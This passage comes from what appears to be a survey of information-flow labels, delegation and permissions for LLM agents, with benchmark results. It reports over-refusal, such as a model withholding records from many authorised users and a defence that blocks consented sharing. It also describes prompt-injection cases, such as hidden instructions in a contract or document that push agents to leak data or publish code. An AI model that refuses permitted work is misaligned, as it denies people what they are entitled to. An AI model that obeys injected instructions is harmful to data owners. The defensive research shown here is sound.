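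The experiment mainly concerned integrity labels, which record whether data comes from a trusted source. FIDES also tracks confidentiality, but its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In the tests, FIDES hid text from the planner only when the text was untrusted. Policies still checked who could receive confidential text, but nobody measured how well the agent worked when confidential text was hidden from the planner. FIDES also doesn't prevent indirect leaks. If the agent books a lawyer after reading the interview, someone watching its calls may guess why, even though the agent shared none of the interview's text.

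An archive would also need to be careful with a policy that lets data go to people outside its label when the decision to send it came from a trusted context. Costa and colleagues note that a system can allow this on the assumption that the user intended it, and Kolluri and colleagues use such a rule for tools that send data out. The rule makes sense when the user owns the data. In the interview case, Chen's instruction to email Dana is trusted and intentional, so the rule would let the summary be sent even though the university prohibits it. The archive should check the recipients every time, whoever gave the instruction.

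### Better plans and longer memories

Kolluri and colleagues thought that agents broke label policies partly because they weren't given the policies. Their agent, Prudentia, which is built on FIDES, can see the labels and each tool's rules, and has to justify opening a variable before it does so. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If the system has labelled a harmless email untrusted and the email lists ten chores, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

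On the AgentDojo benchmark, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a second benchmark, Prudentia needed no approvals, but none of the tasks required the agent to read a result before choosing its next step. The researchers counted the approvals an agent would have needed and assumed that a person would grant them.

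Prudentia lets the user vouch for untrusted data but not declassify confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation, and they prefer to ask about each action. Asking each time suits Dana's email, since the university may be willing to send her this summary but not the next one. The request has to go to the university, though, rather than to Chen.

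An agent with memory can reuse restricted data after the task that collected it has ended. SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, stores each result with its label. When Chen returns the next day with a new request, the planner receives a description of the stored result, such as "summary of interview 12", but not the text. It then writes a complete plan, and SPA checks every flow in that plan before calling any tool. This restores the advance checking that Myers and Liskov had for ordinary programs, but it also prevents the agent from changing the plan in response to a result.

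| SPA | AgentDojo | Version with several linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without label checks | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed with label checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Successful attacks with label checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored text did little harm by itself. When a later request needed an earlier result, the agent retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with the checks on and 95.4% with them off. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the lost tasks to the integrity checks, which reject plans that act on outside information. An agent that mostly reads its own archive's files might therefore lose fewer tasks.

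### Memory that several people share

SPA keeps one user's results for that user's later requests. When several people use the same agent, the system also has to decide which of them may see each memory. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), developed at Microsoft, labels each memory private or public. A private memory is available only to the user whose conversation produced it, and a public one is available to everybody. A language model chooses the label and the search index enforces it, so a user's search never returns another user's private memories.

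The model chose the correct label 96.0% of the time in a test with 672 interactions and 93 simulated users. The index enforces whatever label the model chooses, so if the model marks a private fact as public, every user can retrieve it. The scheme also has no label for something that Chen and Dana may see but Eli may not. If Chen tells the agent about Ana's asylum claim, the memory belongs to Chen, and only Chen, not Ana, can correct or delete it.

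Finer labels help only if the system checks them everywhere a memory can be read. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of MemClaw, a commercial service that can limit a memory to one agent, a team or a whole customer organisation. An agent could retrieve a memory outside its limits by requesting it directly by its identifier. The service still kept different customers' data apart, and its operator fixed the fault during the study. Some of the researchers work for the company behind MemClaw, so their report of the fault is more credible than their favourable results. In one of those favourable results, the service could trace a memory back through four steps of derivation and identify who wrote the memory at each step, in all 50 tests. Such a record would help Ana, because an archive could use it to find the notes derived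 from her interview.

### Combining rows in a database

Structured data is easier to track than prose, because a database can identify which rows contributed to each result. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) uses this to set rules on how an agent's queries may combine records. For example, a hospital might let a doctor see customer profiles and health records separately, but prohibit matching them by customer unless a consent record exists. Another rule could allow the database to return only results that combine many people's records.

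A program called Passant rewrites each query so that the database checks the rules as it computes the answer. The check does not use a language model, and it added almost no running time on five database systems. The university could use a rule enforced this way to stop an agent from matching the list of interviewees with the table of anonymous answers.

However, Passant checks each query separately. Dana worked out that Ana had been in prison by comparing two counts, one covering twenty people and the other nineteen, which would each satisfy a rule that requires groups of at least ten. The rules also apply only inside the database, so once a model has turned the results into a paragraph, another system has to keep the label attached to that text.

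### When a model judges what is safe to release

If everything derived from the interview keeps its restrictions, an agent that has read the interview can't even tell Dana that the project is on schedule. Asking every owner about every message would be slow. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlowSeal, which uses a language model to pick out the messages that need no permission.

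The archive first registers each protected record with its owner, its text and the people who may receive it. FlowSeal keeps track of which records the agent has read. If the agent writes a summary from two records, the summary needs authorisation for both. The agent can make four special calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| ListRecords | Lists the protected records and their owners, without the text |
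| CheckDataOwners | Finds which records a draft draws on and whether the recipient may have them |
| RequestAccess | Asks for consent to send certain records to a certain recipient for a stated purpose |
| Declassify | Approves a draft or returns it with the protected information removed |

A confused agent might never make these calls, so FlowSeal doesn't rely on them. Code outside the model intercepts every outgoing message, letting it through if the recipient is authorised and blocking it if the recipient is banned. For anyone else, the code sends the draft to a content checker, a separate language model that labels it "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The checker receives only the draft and the protected records, so nobody can use the conversation to manipulate it.

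Shim and colleagues ran most of their tests on 105 scenarios, three times each. Their three new attacks obtained between 13% and 90% of the sensitive items from agents with five earlier defences, all of which depend on a model recognising that a request is a privacy matter. Against FlowSeal, the same attacks obtained between 0.5% and 2.3%, and no attack obtained more than 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the earlier defences. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced the leak rate of one attack from 34.7% to zero. The researchers didn't compare FlowSeal with FIDES.

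FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover cases where the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". Two further tests show how much depends on the checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they let all such messages through, one attack's leak rate rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. The code guarantees a check, but the result still depends on a model, whose main weakness is failing to detect protected information that has been reworded. This is a serious problem for an archive because summaries reword the interviews.

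FlowSeal also blocks too much. In another test, the data subject agreed to every request, so the agent should have shared the data. FlowSeal's agent shared it in only 32.7% of cases, compared with between 61% and 86% for agents with the four earlier defences tested. Shim and colleagues explain that their agent asked for consent less often, averaging 0.71 requests per run compared with about one for the others, but that difference seems too small to account for the whole gap.

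For Dana's email, the checker should answer "BLOCKED", since its instructions cover any summary of a protected record. The agent would then call RequestAccess, and FlowSeal would ask the record's owner, but each record has only one. If the owner is Ana, she agrees and the summary goes out against the university's rule. If the owner is the university, nobody asks Ana. FlowSeal would need to keep separate owners within each label, as in Myers and Liskov's model, and get consent from each owner whose list leaves Dana out.

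### Terms that don't fit in a label

A confidentiality label in Myers and Liskov's model contains only owners and readers, and several of the interview's terms concern something else.

Ana allows research, but once Dana is on Ana's list of readers, the label lets the summary reach Dana for any purpose. The archive could get closer to Ana's terms by listing a role, such as "Dana, working on the migration project", because the model allows roles as readers. This would still depend on Dana using the right role. Ben's ban on AI training has a similar problem. The archive can keep a hosting company off Ben's list, but that also stops the company from producing a summary, which Ben never prohibited.

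The label can't enforce the duty to credit Ben, because the label is the same whether or not a quotation names him. It can't enforce deletion either. If Ana withdraws, the archive can remove everyone from her list on the file, but existing copies keep their old labels. The usage-control monitor described earlier has to handle both credit and deletion.

The archive could partly enforce Ana's ban on disclosing her name by storing the name separately, under a stricter label than the rest of the transcript. This stops working once a model reads the two together, because everything it writes afterward carries the stricter label.

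One solution is to write the required processing into the policy. *PICACHV (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025)* describes a monitor for data analysis whose policies list the steps that data must go through before release, such as redaction or grouping. The American health research programme All of Us, for example, requires researchers to report on groups of at least twenty patients. The monitor works on tables, so suppose the archive has coded its interviews into one. If Ana requires redaction of names and the university requires groups of twenty, their policies are

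Ana: redact → release

University: group by at least 20 → release

and the combined policy is

redact → group by at least 20 → release

The result meets both owners' requirements and still allows some information to be released, which limiting access to readers on both owners' lists often doesn't. But if two owners set requirements of the same kind, the monitor accepts only the operations that both allow. If Ana accepts only removing names and another interviewee accepts only replacing them with codes, no operation satisfies both, and the combined table can't be released until one of them agrees to the other's method.

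## How does delegation limit what an agent may do with data?

The labels and policies described so far are data-side rules, which are attached to the interview and apply to anyone who requests it. Chen's agent is also subject to caller-side rules, which apply to the agent itself and begin with what Chen has allowed it to do. Delegation means that Chen gives the agent some of Chen's own authority.

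Chen can't delegate authority that Chen lacks. As a staff member, Chen can read the interview and let an agent read it too, but Chen can't grant exceptions to the staff-only rule, so telling an agent to email Dana doesn't make the email permissible. The agent also shouldn't get all of Chen's access, since Chen may be able to open every interview in the archive and the agent needs only one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but granting access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. Under that approach, an agent could search the archive's catalogue at any time but would need a new permission, lasting perhaps an afternoon, to open Ana's interview.

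### The confused deputy

A program with broad permissions can end up using them for someone who has fewer. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had let the compiler write to any file in its own folder so that it could record usage statistics there, but the folder also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

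The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have worked, because some users had good reasons to write to that folder. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have had none for them.

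An AI agent with a broad credential, such as a password or token that opens the whole archive, can be a confused deputy too. Suppose the university gives an archive assistant such a credential and lets both Chen and Dana message it. Dana asks for a summary of Ana's interview. The archive releases the file because the assistant's credential is valid, so Dana gets information that she isn't allowed to have under the university's rule. To prevent this, the assistant would have to request the file with the authority of whichever person it is working for, Chen or Dana.

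This is harder for an agent than for a compiler, which had separate code for its two jobs. A language model reads requests and documents together, which exposes it to prompt injection. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and a clause hidden in the contract tells the agent to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that such an instruction can succeed only if the agent has the authority to carry it out. An agent that can't send messages outside the university can't leak the contract this way, even if it tries to follow the hidden instruction.

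### From Chen to a second agent

Chen's agent may ask a second agent to check its draft. Tran-Truong and colleagues describe a monitor that records what each agent may do in a grant. Here is how two grants might look for this task:

| Part of the grant | Chen's agent | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | migration/summary | migration/summary/check |
| Data | Interview, project plan | Interview |
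| Operations | Read, send, delegate | Read, send |
| Destinations | Chen, project folder | Project folder |
| Further delegations allowed | 1 | 0 |

A delegated grant cannot allow more than the grant it comes from. The checking agent's purpose must fall within that of Chen's agent, its data, operations and destinations must be subsets of those allowed to Chen's agent, and it must be allowed fewer further delegations. The monitor checks these limits before creating the grant, so it would refuse if Chen's agent tried to add Dana to the checking agent's destinations. It also checks each later action against the grant.

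Tran-Truong and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 45 office tasks. Two open models tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of them, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the monitor reduced the leak rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks. The researchers also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of a message can't prevent leaks to a destination that the grant allows and outsiders can observe. So if the university approves the email and Dana joins the list of destinations, the grant won't stop the agent from putting Ana's name in the email, and preventing that requires a check on the text itself.

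Muruaga adds prohibited combinations of actions to the grant. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the second agent gets

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

where R is the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the prohibited combinations. Permissions shrink at each step because the agent needs both sets to agree, and prohibitions pile up because either set is enough. If Chen's agent may not both read an interview and email an outsider in one session, no agent further down the chain can drop that restriction.

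Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether the attack would have led a model to make that call. On AgentDojo, the system reduced the share of attacks that got data out from 75–100% to zero in all four areas of work. It also reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting.

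In practice, these limits are often lost when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe how a first agent may summarise the user's task, give a second agent only part of it, and leave that agent to call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Ana's terms can get lost in the same way. If Chen's agent pastes a passage into a message saying "please check this", the checking agent receives no indication that the passage came from an interview with conditions attached.

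### What an OAuth token contains

Most online services handle delegation with OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see a user's calendar. If the user agrees, an authorization server gives the app an access token to present in place of the user's password. An extension lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service in the chain. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways to do this. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Chen, and the archive can't tell the agent from Chen. With delegation, it identifies both. In simplified form, the checking agent's token might contain:

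```
subject         Chen
current actor   checking agent
earlier actor   Chen's agent
audience        archive server
scope           interviews:read
expires         15:00
```

The audience is the service that should accept the token, and the scope is what the token allows there. Under the standard, the earlier actor is "informational only", and the archive must not consider it when deciding on access. An archive that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because it distrusts an agent in the middle of the chain.

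The token leaves out most of what the interview's terms depend on:

| What the archive needs to know | In the token? |
|---|---|
| Whom the agent acts for | Yes |
| What it may do, where and until when | Yes |
| What the data is for | No |
| Whether it must credit Ben | No |
| What the agent has already read | No |
| Whether Ana still consents | No |

The university could define a scope such as "interviews:read:research", but other archives wouldn't know what it meant, because each service defines its own scopes.

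Scopes can also grant more than anyone intended. An agent that requests several scopes for several services in one token is asking for every scope at every service. Suppose Chen's agent needs to read from the archive and send mail from Chen's mailbox. If it requests one token for both, it also asks for permission to read Chen's mail. Requesting a separate token for each service would avoid this.

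A more basic mismatch is that the person who gives permission may not own the data. OAuth calls that person the "resource owner", which is accurate for Chen's calendar but not for the interview. Chen presses "Allow" without owning any part of the interview, and Ana, Ben and the university's archivist never see the screen. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity arose in a similar way, because the customer had agreed to the agent's visit but Amazon had not.

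Several groups are trying to improve the record of the delegation chain. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that the current standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six formats that disclose different amounts of the chain. A better record would help an auditor, but as Muruaga notes, recording a chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it, so the last agent can still have as much authority as the first.

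### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July, builds on OAuth. It makes authorization optional, and its rules apply to connections over the web, not to a tool that runs on the agent's own machine. With authorization switched on, Chen's agent would get the interview like this:

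1. The agent asks the archive's server for the file without a token. The server refuses and should reply with the scope the agent needs.
2. The agent requests a token with that scope and specifies the archive's server as the target. Chen approves.
3. The server checks that it is the token's intended target, then returns the interview.
4. If the agent later wants to write notes to the archive, the server refuses and replies with the missing scope. The agent then requests a new token that combines its old scopes with the new one.

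Because of the last step, the agent needn't request every scope at the start. But its authority grows as it works, because each new token includes the earlier scopes, even those the agent no longer needs. Developers who want authority to match the task would have to start a new session for each task or remove scopes themselves.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits a server from accepting tokens meant for other services or passing the agent's token to another service, which prevents a token for one service from being used at another. If the archive's server fetches interviews from a separate storage company, it needs a separate token for that company. However, if that token gives the server access to everything in storage, the storage company can't tell whether a request is for Chen or for Dana, and the server becomes the confused deputy. Token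 exchange could prevent this by keeping Chen as the subject of the second token.

The July revision of MCP didn't change what tokens can express. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes the changes as refinements that introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. An archive that uses MCP still needs another way to apply Ana's and Ben's terms.

### Looking up the chain at each request

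A token's contents stay the same once the server has issued it, even if the circumstances change. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, instead keep the delegations in a live database and check them whenever an agent asks for something. They define six types of delegation, which Chen could use as follows:

- full: the agent may do whatever Chen may do
- scoped: the agent may read only this interview
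- conditional: the agent may read it only on the university's machines
- depth-limited: the agent may delegate once more, but no further
- temporary: the delegation ends at five o'clock
- group: the delegation counts only if Chen and an archivist both approve it

In Ibrahim and Li's system, an agent may open a file only if some person is allowed to open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the file belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system never grants an agent access unless all three conditions hold. The system adds these rules to an organisation's existing ones without changing what people may do. In tests with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under seven milliseconds, although in the largest tests the average check took about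 twice as long as it did without agents.

In one example, a developer called Alice delegates to a planning agent, which lets a second agent read documents and a third change code. If a document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, the reading agent can't obey it because it has no authority over code. But limiting each agent's authority doesn't stop text from moving between agents, so the attack could still succeed if the reading agent repeated the instruction in its report and the planner passed it to the third agent, which does have that authority.

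The proof also does not prevent a confused deputy problem. It guarantees that an authorised person has delegated to the agent, but not that this person made the current request. If Chen and Dana have both delegated to one archive assistant, and the assistant has an active session in the archive's part of the system, it could use Chen's delegation to open the interview while answering Dana. Giving the assistant a separate identity for each user would fix this.

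Group delegation comes closest to what several stakeholders need, since Ana could be one of the people whose approval counts. But Ibrahim and Li suggest checking the approvals before the system records the delegation, so if Ana withdrew hers afterwards, somebody would still have to remove the delegation.

### Revoking every step

Suppose Chen cancels the task at 14:05, and the checking agent has a token that expires at 15:00. Under the token exchange standard (Jones et al.), cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the checking agent's token, and each system's operator can choose whether it passes revocations on. If the university's system doesn't, the checking agent can keep reading the interview until 15:00. Short-lived tokens, which MCP recommends, only shorten this delay.

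*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes supervisor agents that stop while the agents they started keep running unsupervised. An agent waiting in a queue when the user cancels may also start work later. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore have their monitor revoke every grant that derives from a revoked one. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a check that starts from the agent making the request and works back to the original grant. At each step it verifies the signature, confirms that the authority is no wider than the grant it came from, and looks for a revocation. The whole check runs again each time instead of relying on an earlier result.

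Delegation is more complicated when an agent serves several people. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority is still valid. If Chen cancels but a colleague has given the checking agent a task on the same interview, the agent can reasonably continue for the colleague. Continuing would be wrong if Ana withdraws, because her withdrawal has to stop the work for both Chen and the colleague.

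Ana isn't part of either delegation chain, though. Chen's authority comes from a job at the university, and the agents' authority comes from Chen. If Ana withdraws her consent, all the tokens stay valid, so a system that checks only delegation would let the agents keep using her data. The system also has to check her consent through the permissions attached to the data.

### Chernov's policy profile

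Croissant, the format for describing datasets discussed earlier, lets publishers attach conditions of use but doesn't specify how a program should evaluate them. Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, supplies a procedure. The dataset's description lists the actions it allows and the dataset's current state, such as "passed quality control" or "retracted". For each action, it lists the states in which the action is allowed and the conditions the request must meet. Conditions can use only five operators:

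| Operator | The condition holds if the request's value is | Possible use for the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| min | At least a given number | Groups of at least 20 people |
| max | At most a given number | No more than three quotations |
| in | On a given list | The recipient's institution is the university or a partner |
| equals | The same as a given value | The purpose is research |
| present | Supplied, or absent if the policy requires that | The request includes a project number |

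The list is short on purpose. Each operator has an exact definition, so two programs that follow the profile should reach the same decision, and an auditor can see in one line what the program compared. If a program can't check a condition, it refuses the request. For example, if an archivist writes a condition with a sixth operator, "near", software that doesn't recognise it will block an action that it might otherwise have allowed.

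Implementing even five operators led to two errors, which Chernov found while testing the profile and corrected. An early version accepted a single word where the "in" operator needs a list, and then matched parts of the word, so a policy that allowed "illumina" also allowed "illu". The software also treated "true" as equal to the number 1.

The profile can also be written as an ODRL policy, and four of the five operators already exist in ODRL. Chernov expressed a set of generated policies in three formats, including ODRL, and all 552 decision records matched across the formats. The profile therefore adds the fixed procedure rather than the vocabulary. The profile is also fast. In a real run of a public bioinformatics pipeline controlled by three dataset descriptions, reading the policy from the Croissant description added about 12 microseconds to a decision that took 119.

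The profile covers only part of the interview's terms. It has no duties, so it can't require credit for Ben or deletion for Ana. It has no counters, so it can limit quotations in one request but not over a whole project. It can record a retention period but doesn't apply it. It also doesn't check who supplied the values in a request, so it can't verify a stated purpose.

Ana's withdrawal fits better, because an archivist could change the interview's state to "withdrawn", which allows no action, and every later request would fail. But a copy of the description at Dana's institution would keep the old state until somebody updated it.

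### What each side can't see

Chernov argues that neither side's rules can replace the other's. If P_caller is the set of requests that the caller side permits and P_data the set that the data side permits, then in general

P_caller ⊈ P_data and P_data ⊈ P_caller

A dataset's rules may require that it has passed quality control, which can't be determined from the agent's credentials, while the agent's rules may require a current security approval, which can't be determined from the dataset's description. Each set of rules will then permit some requests that the other refuses.

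Chernov generated 184 requests from three real dataset descriptions and four invented callers. One caller had broad rights, one had limits that matched the dataset's, one could only inspect data, and one had an expired approval.

| | Data side permits | Data side refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Caller side permits | 12 | 23 |
| Caller side refuses | 12 | 137 |

A system that checked only the caller would have allowed 35 requests, including 23 that violated the dataset's conditions. Three of those 23 failed because of the dataset's state, and the other 20 broke conditions that the caller's rules didn't contain. A system that checked only the data would have allowed 24 requests, including 12 that exceeded the caller's limits. Six of those 12 involved the lapsed approval, and four involved rights the caller didn't have.

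These shares would change with different callers, and they don't estimate how often the two sides disagree in practice. Chernov wrote the caller policies as models instead of taking them from a real product, and the requests were chosen to include many violations.

The argument depends on what each side can look up, not on the counts. Chernov gave the callers the dataset's name but not its state. A caller-side system that fetched the state before every request could apply the same rule, and XACML has long combined facts about the user and the data in one decision. Someone on the data side would still have to write the rule and keep the state up to date. Requests would also have to go through that system, which is hard to ensure once a copy of the data has moved to another organisation.

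### Both permissions, in one record

An agent's request should therefore go ahead only if it has a valid delegation and the data-side policy permits the use. Chernov calls this deny-overrides, but it is stricter than the version described earlier, because an action that either the delegation or the policy leaves out counts as refused. When the archive writes the data-side policy, it has to decide what Ben's silence about summaries means, or the software will treat that silence as a refusal.

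| Request | Delegation | Data side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checking agent reads the interview | Valid | Permits | Allowed |
| The same, after Chen cancels | Revoked | Permits | Refused |
| The same, after Ana withdraws | Valid | Refuses | Refused |
| Chen's agent emails Dana | Valid for Chen's mailbox | Refuses | Refused |
| The same, after the university approves it | Valid for Chen's mailbox | Permits | Allowed |

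The system should record both answers, including the conditions that passed. If it recorded only the refusal, nobody could tell later whether it had consulted the other side. Chernov's record also lists the decision that each of five rules for combining the two sides would have produced, so a reader can see whether the choice of rule affected the outcome. For Dana's email, the record would show that Chen's delegation was valid and that the staff-only rule caused the refusal, so Chen would know to ask the university instead of giving the agent more authority.

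## How well do language models respect several people's permissions?

Even when a request passes both the delegation check and the data-side check, the model decides what to write. In an office without these checks, the model also decides whether to allow the request. Chen's agent would then have to read Ana's, Ben's and the university's terms, keep track of whose terms are whose, and work out which ones apply to whoever is asking.

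### One role for every user

Most chat models learn from conversations made up of a system message from the developer, messages from a user, and the assistant's replies. If Chen and Dana both write to the archive's assistant, the software usually merges their requests into one user message, with each person's name in the text. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* describes how training builds in the assumption of a single user. Developers first train the model to give one good response to everything in the conversation. They then usually train it on people's preferences, which they reduce to a single score for each response. A response that pleases Chen and harms Ana gets only one score, so this training does little to teach the model to keep their interests separate.

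The model can still read the names. The researchers tried three ways of writing them, including putting a colon after the name and putting tags around each person's message, and the format made little difference to how well models protected restricted information.

### Three tests with simulated users

The paper's benchmark, Muses-Bench, covers 26 models and has three tests:

| Test | What the agent must do | Cases | Measure |
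|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Choose which users' requests to accept, then carry them out | 304 for choosing, 1,298 for carrying out | Selection score and accuracy |
| Access control | Give a restricted record only to people on a list | 216 | Privacy and utility |
| Meetings | Find a time that suits every required person | 216 | Success rate |

The users are invented employees with job titles and authority levels from 1 to 10. In the access and meeting tests, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays them. The selection score, known as F₁, penalises both accepting a request that the agent should refuse and refusing one that it should accept:

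F₁ = 2 × (correctly accepted) / (accepted + should have been accepted)

If an agent should accept three requests and accepts those three plus a fourth, it scores 6/7, or about 86 out of 100.

Privacy is the share of unauthorised users who get no restricted information, and utility is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
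|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

### Privacy by refusing

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave the record to the wrong person, but it also withheld it from about four in ten authorised people. A program that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, so the privacy score means little without the utility score. If the archive's assistant ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, it might protect Ana's interview but refuse Chen, whom the university allows to read it. GLM-5.3 comes close to GPT-5.6 Sol on privacy and serves far more authorised users, so a model can protect the record without refusing so many of them.

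The researchers also reran the access test with one user at a time. GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorised users when they were alone with it, but only 60.3% when others were present, some of them trying to get around the rules. It could evidently apply the list, but the other users made it more restrictive. It leaked in 32% of cases when alone with an unauthorised user, but in none when others were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, however, fell from 89.6 with one user to 78.3 with several. An archive therefore can't predict how a shared assistant will behave by testing it with one person.

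Models also tend to protect privacy less well as a conversation continues. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In a separate comparison of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100. All five became slightly more useful to authorised users over the same rounds, which suggests that some models grow more willing to share information. Starting a new session for each request might help, though the researchers didn't test that.

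### When people ask for incompatible things

In the instruction test, the prompt tells the agent to follow the user with more authority when requests conflict. Nearly every model was less accurate on conflicting requests than on compatible ones. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3, and from 86 to 62 for the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Conflict between users may not explain the whole drop in scores. In an appendix, the researchers gave each model only a top-ranked user's request. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points, so the other requests had been lowering its score. GPT-5.2 rose only from 77.3 to 77.7, still well below the 88.4 it scored on compatible requests. Its difficulty with the conflict cases seems to come from their harder instructions rather than from the disagreement between users.

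Another appendix test gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title. Three of the four models followed the stated authority, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. Ana has no title at the university, so a model that favours senior job titles might side with the director even where the policy gives Ana the final decision.

The researchers tried two remedies for the conflicting requests. One added a verified list of users, roles and authority levels to the prompt, with a procedure for settling conflicts. The other was a filter that passed only the top-ranked users' requests to the model.

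| Model | Accuracy with the policy in the prompt | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 → 68.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 → 81.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 55.2 |

Stating the policy helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other two changes in that column could be due to chance. The filter clearly helped GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-30B did worse with the filter, which could also be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that a filter may remove context the model needs. This filter was given information about whose requests should win, which a real filter would have to determine.

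The access test used neither remedy, but its prompt named the authorised users and told the model to refuse everyone else. Most models still leaked information, which is a reason to put the limits in code, as *Harness-MU* and the proxies in the next section do.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark uses a preset ranking, from interns at level 1 to chief executives at level 9 or 10. No such ranking applies to Ana, Ben and the university, because their authority depends on the claim. Ana decides about her name, and the university decides about its staff-only rule. Nobody in the access test disputes who belongs on the list, which is what Ana and the university disagree about. Everyone with a claim in the benchmark also either takes part in the conversation or appears only as an entry in the rules. The benchmark therefore doesn't test a conflict between an absent data subject, a creator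 and an institution.

The researchers don't recommend their ranking for real use. They say that authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

The cases are also synthetic. Human raters gave a sample of 60 an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5, but the meeting scores depend on which model simulates the users. When GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek-V3 in that role, success fell by 3 to 28 points, and Qwen3-30B dropped from first to last among the three models retested. The absolute success rates and small differences between models therefore may not hold with real people.

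### People who are discussed but absent

An assistant that remembers a lot about someone can reveal it while writing to somebody else. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented people who have an average of 147 facts each. Models wrote messages on their behalf to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. GPT-5 labelled in advance which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, and the researchers scored only the clear cases.

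A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once where it didn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote every message five times, the figure reached 25.1%. It also left out over 40% of the facts that the messages needed. Models tended to pick the right subject but the wrong details, so a message to a financial aid office would include both necessary and unnecessary financial facts. Because leaks accumulate, an agent that handles one summary of Ana's interview well may still leak facts about her over a year of routine correspondence.

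Training can reduce these leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same benchmark. After 48 tasks it had leaked about 26% of the facts, but a version trained to judge what suits each recipient leaked less than 5%.

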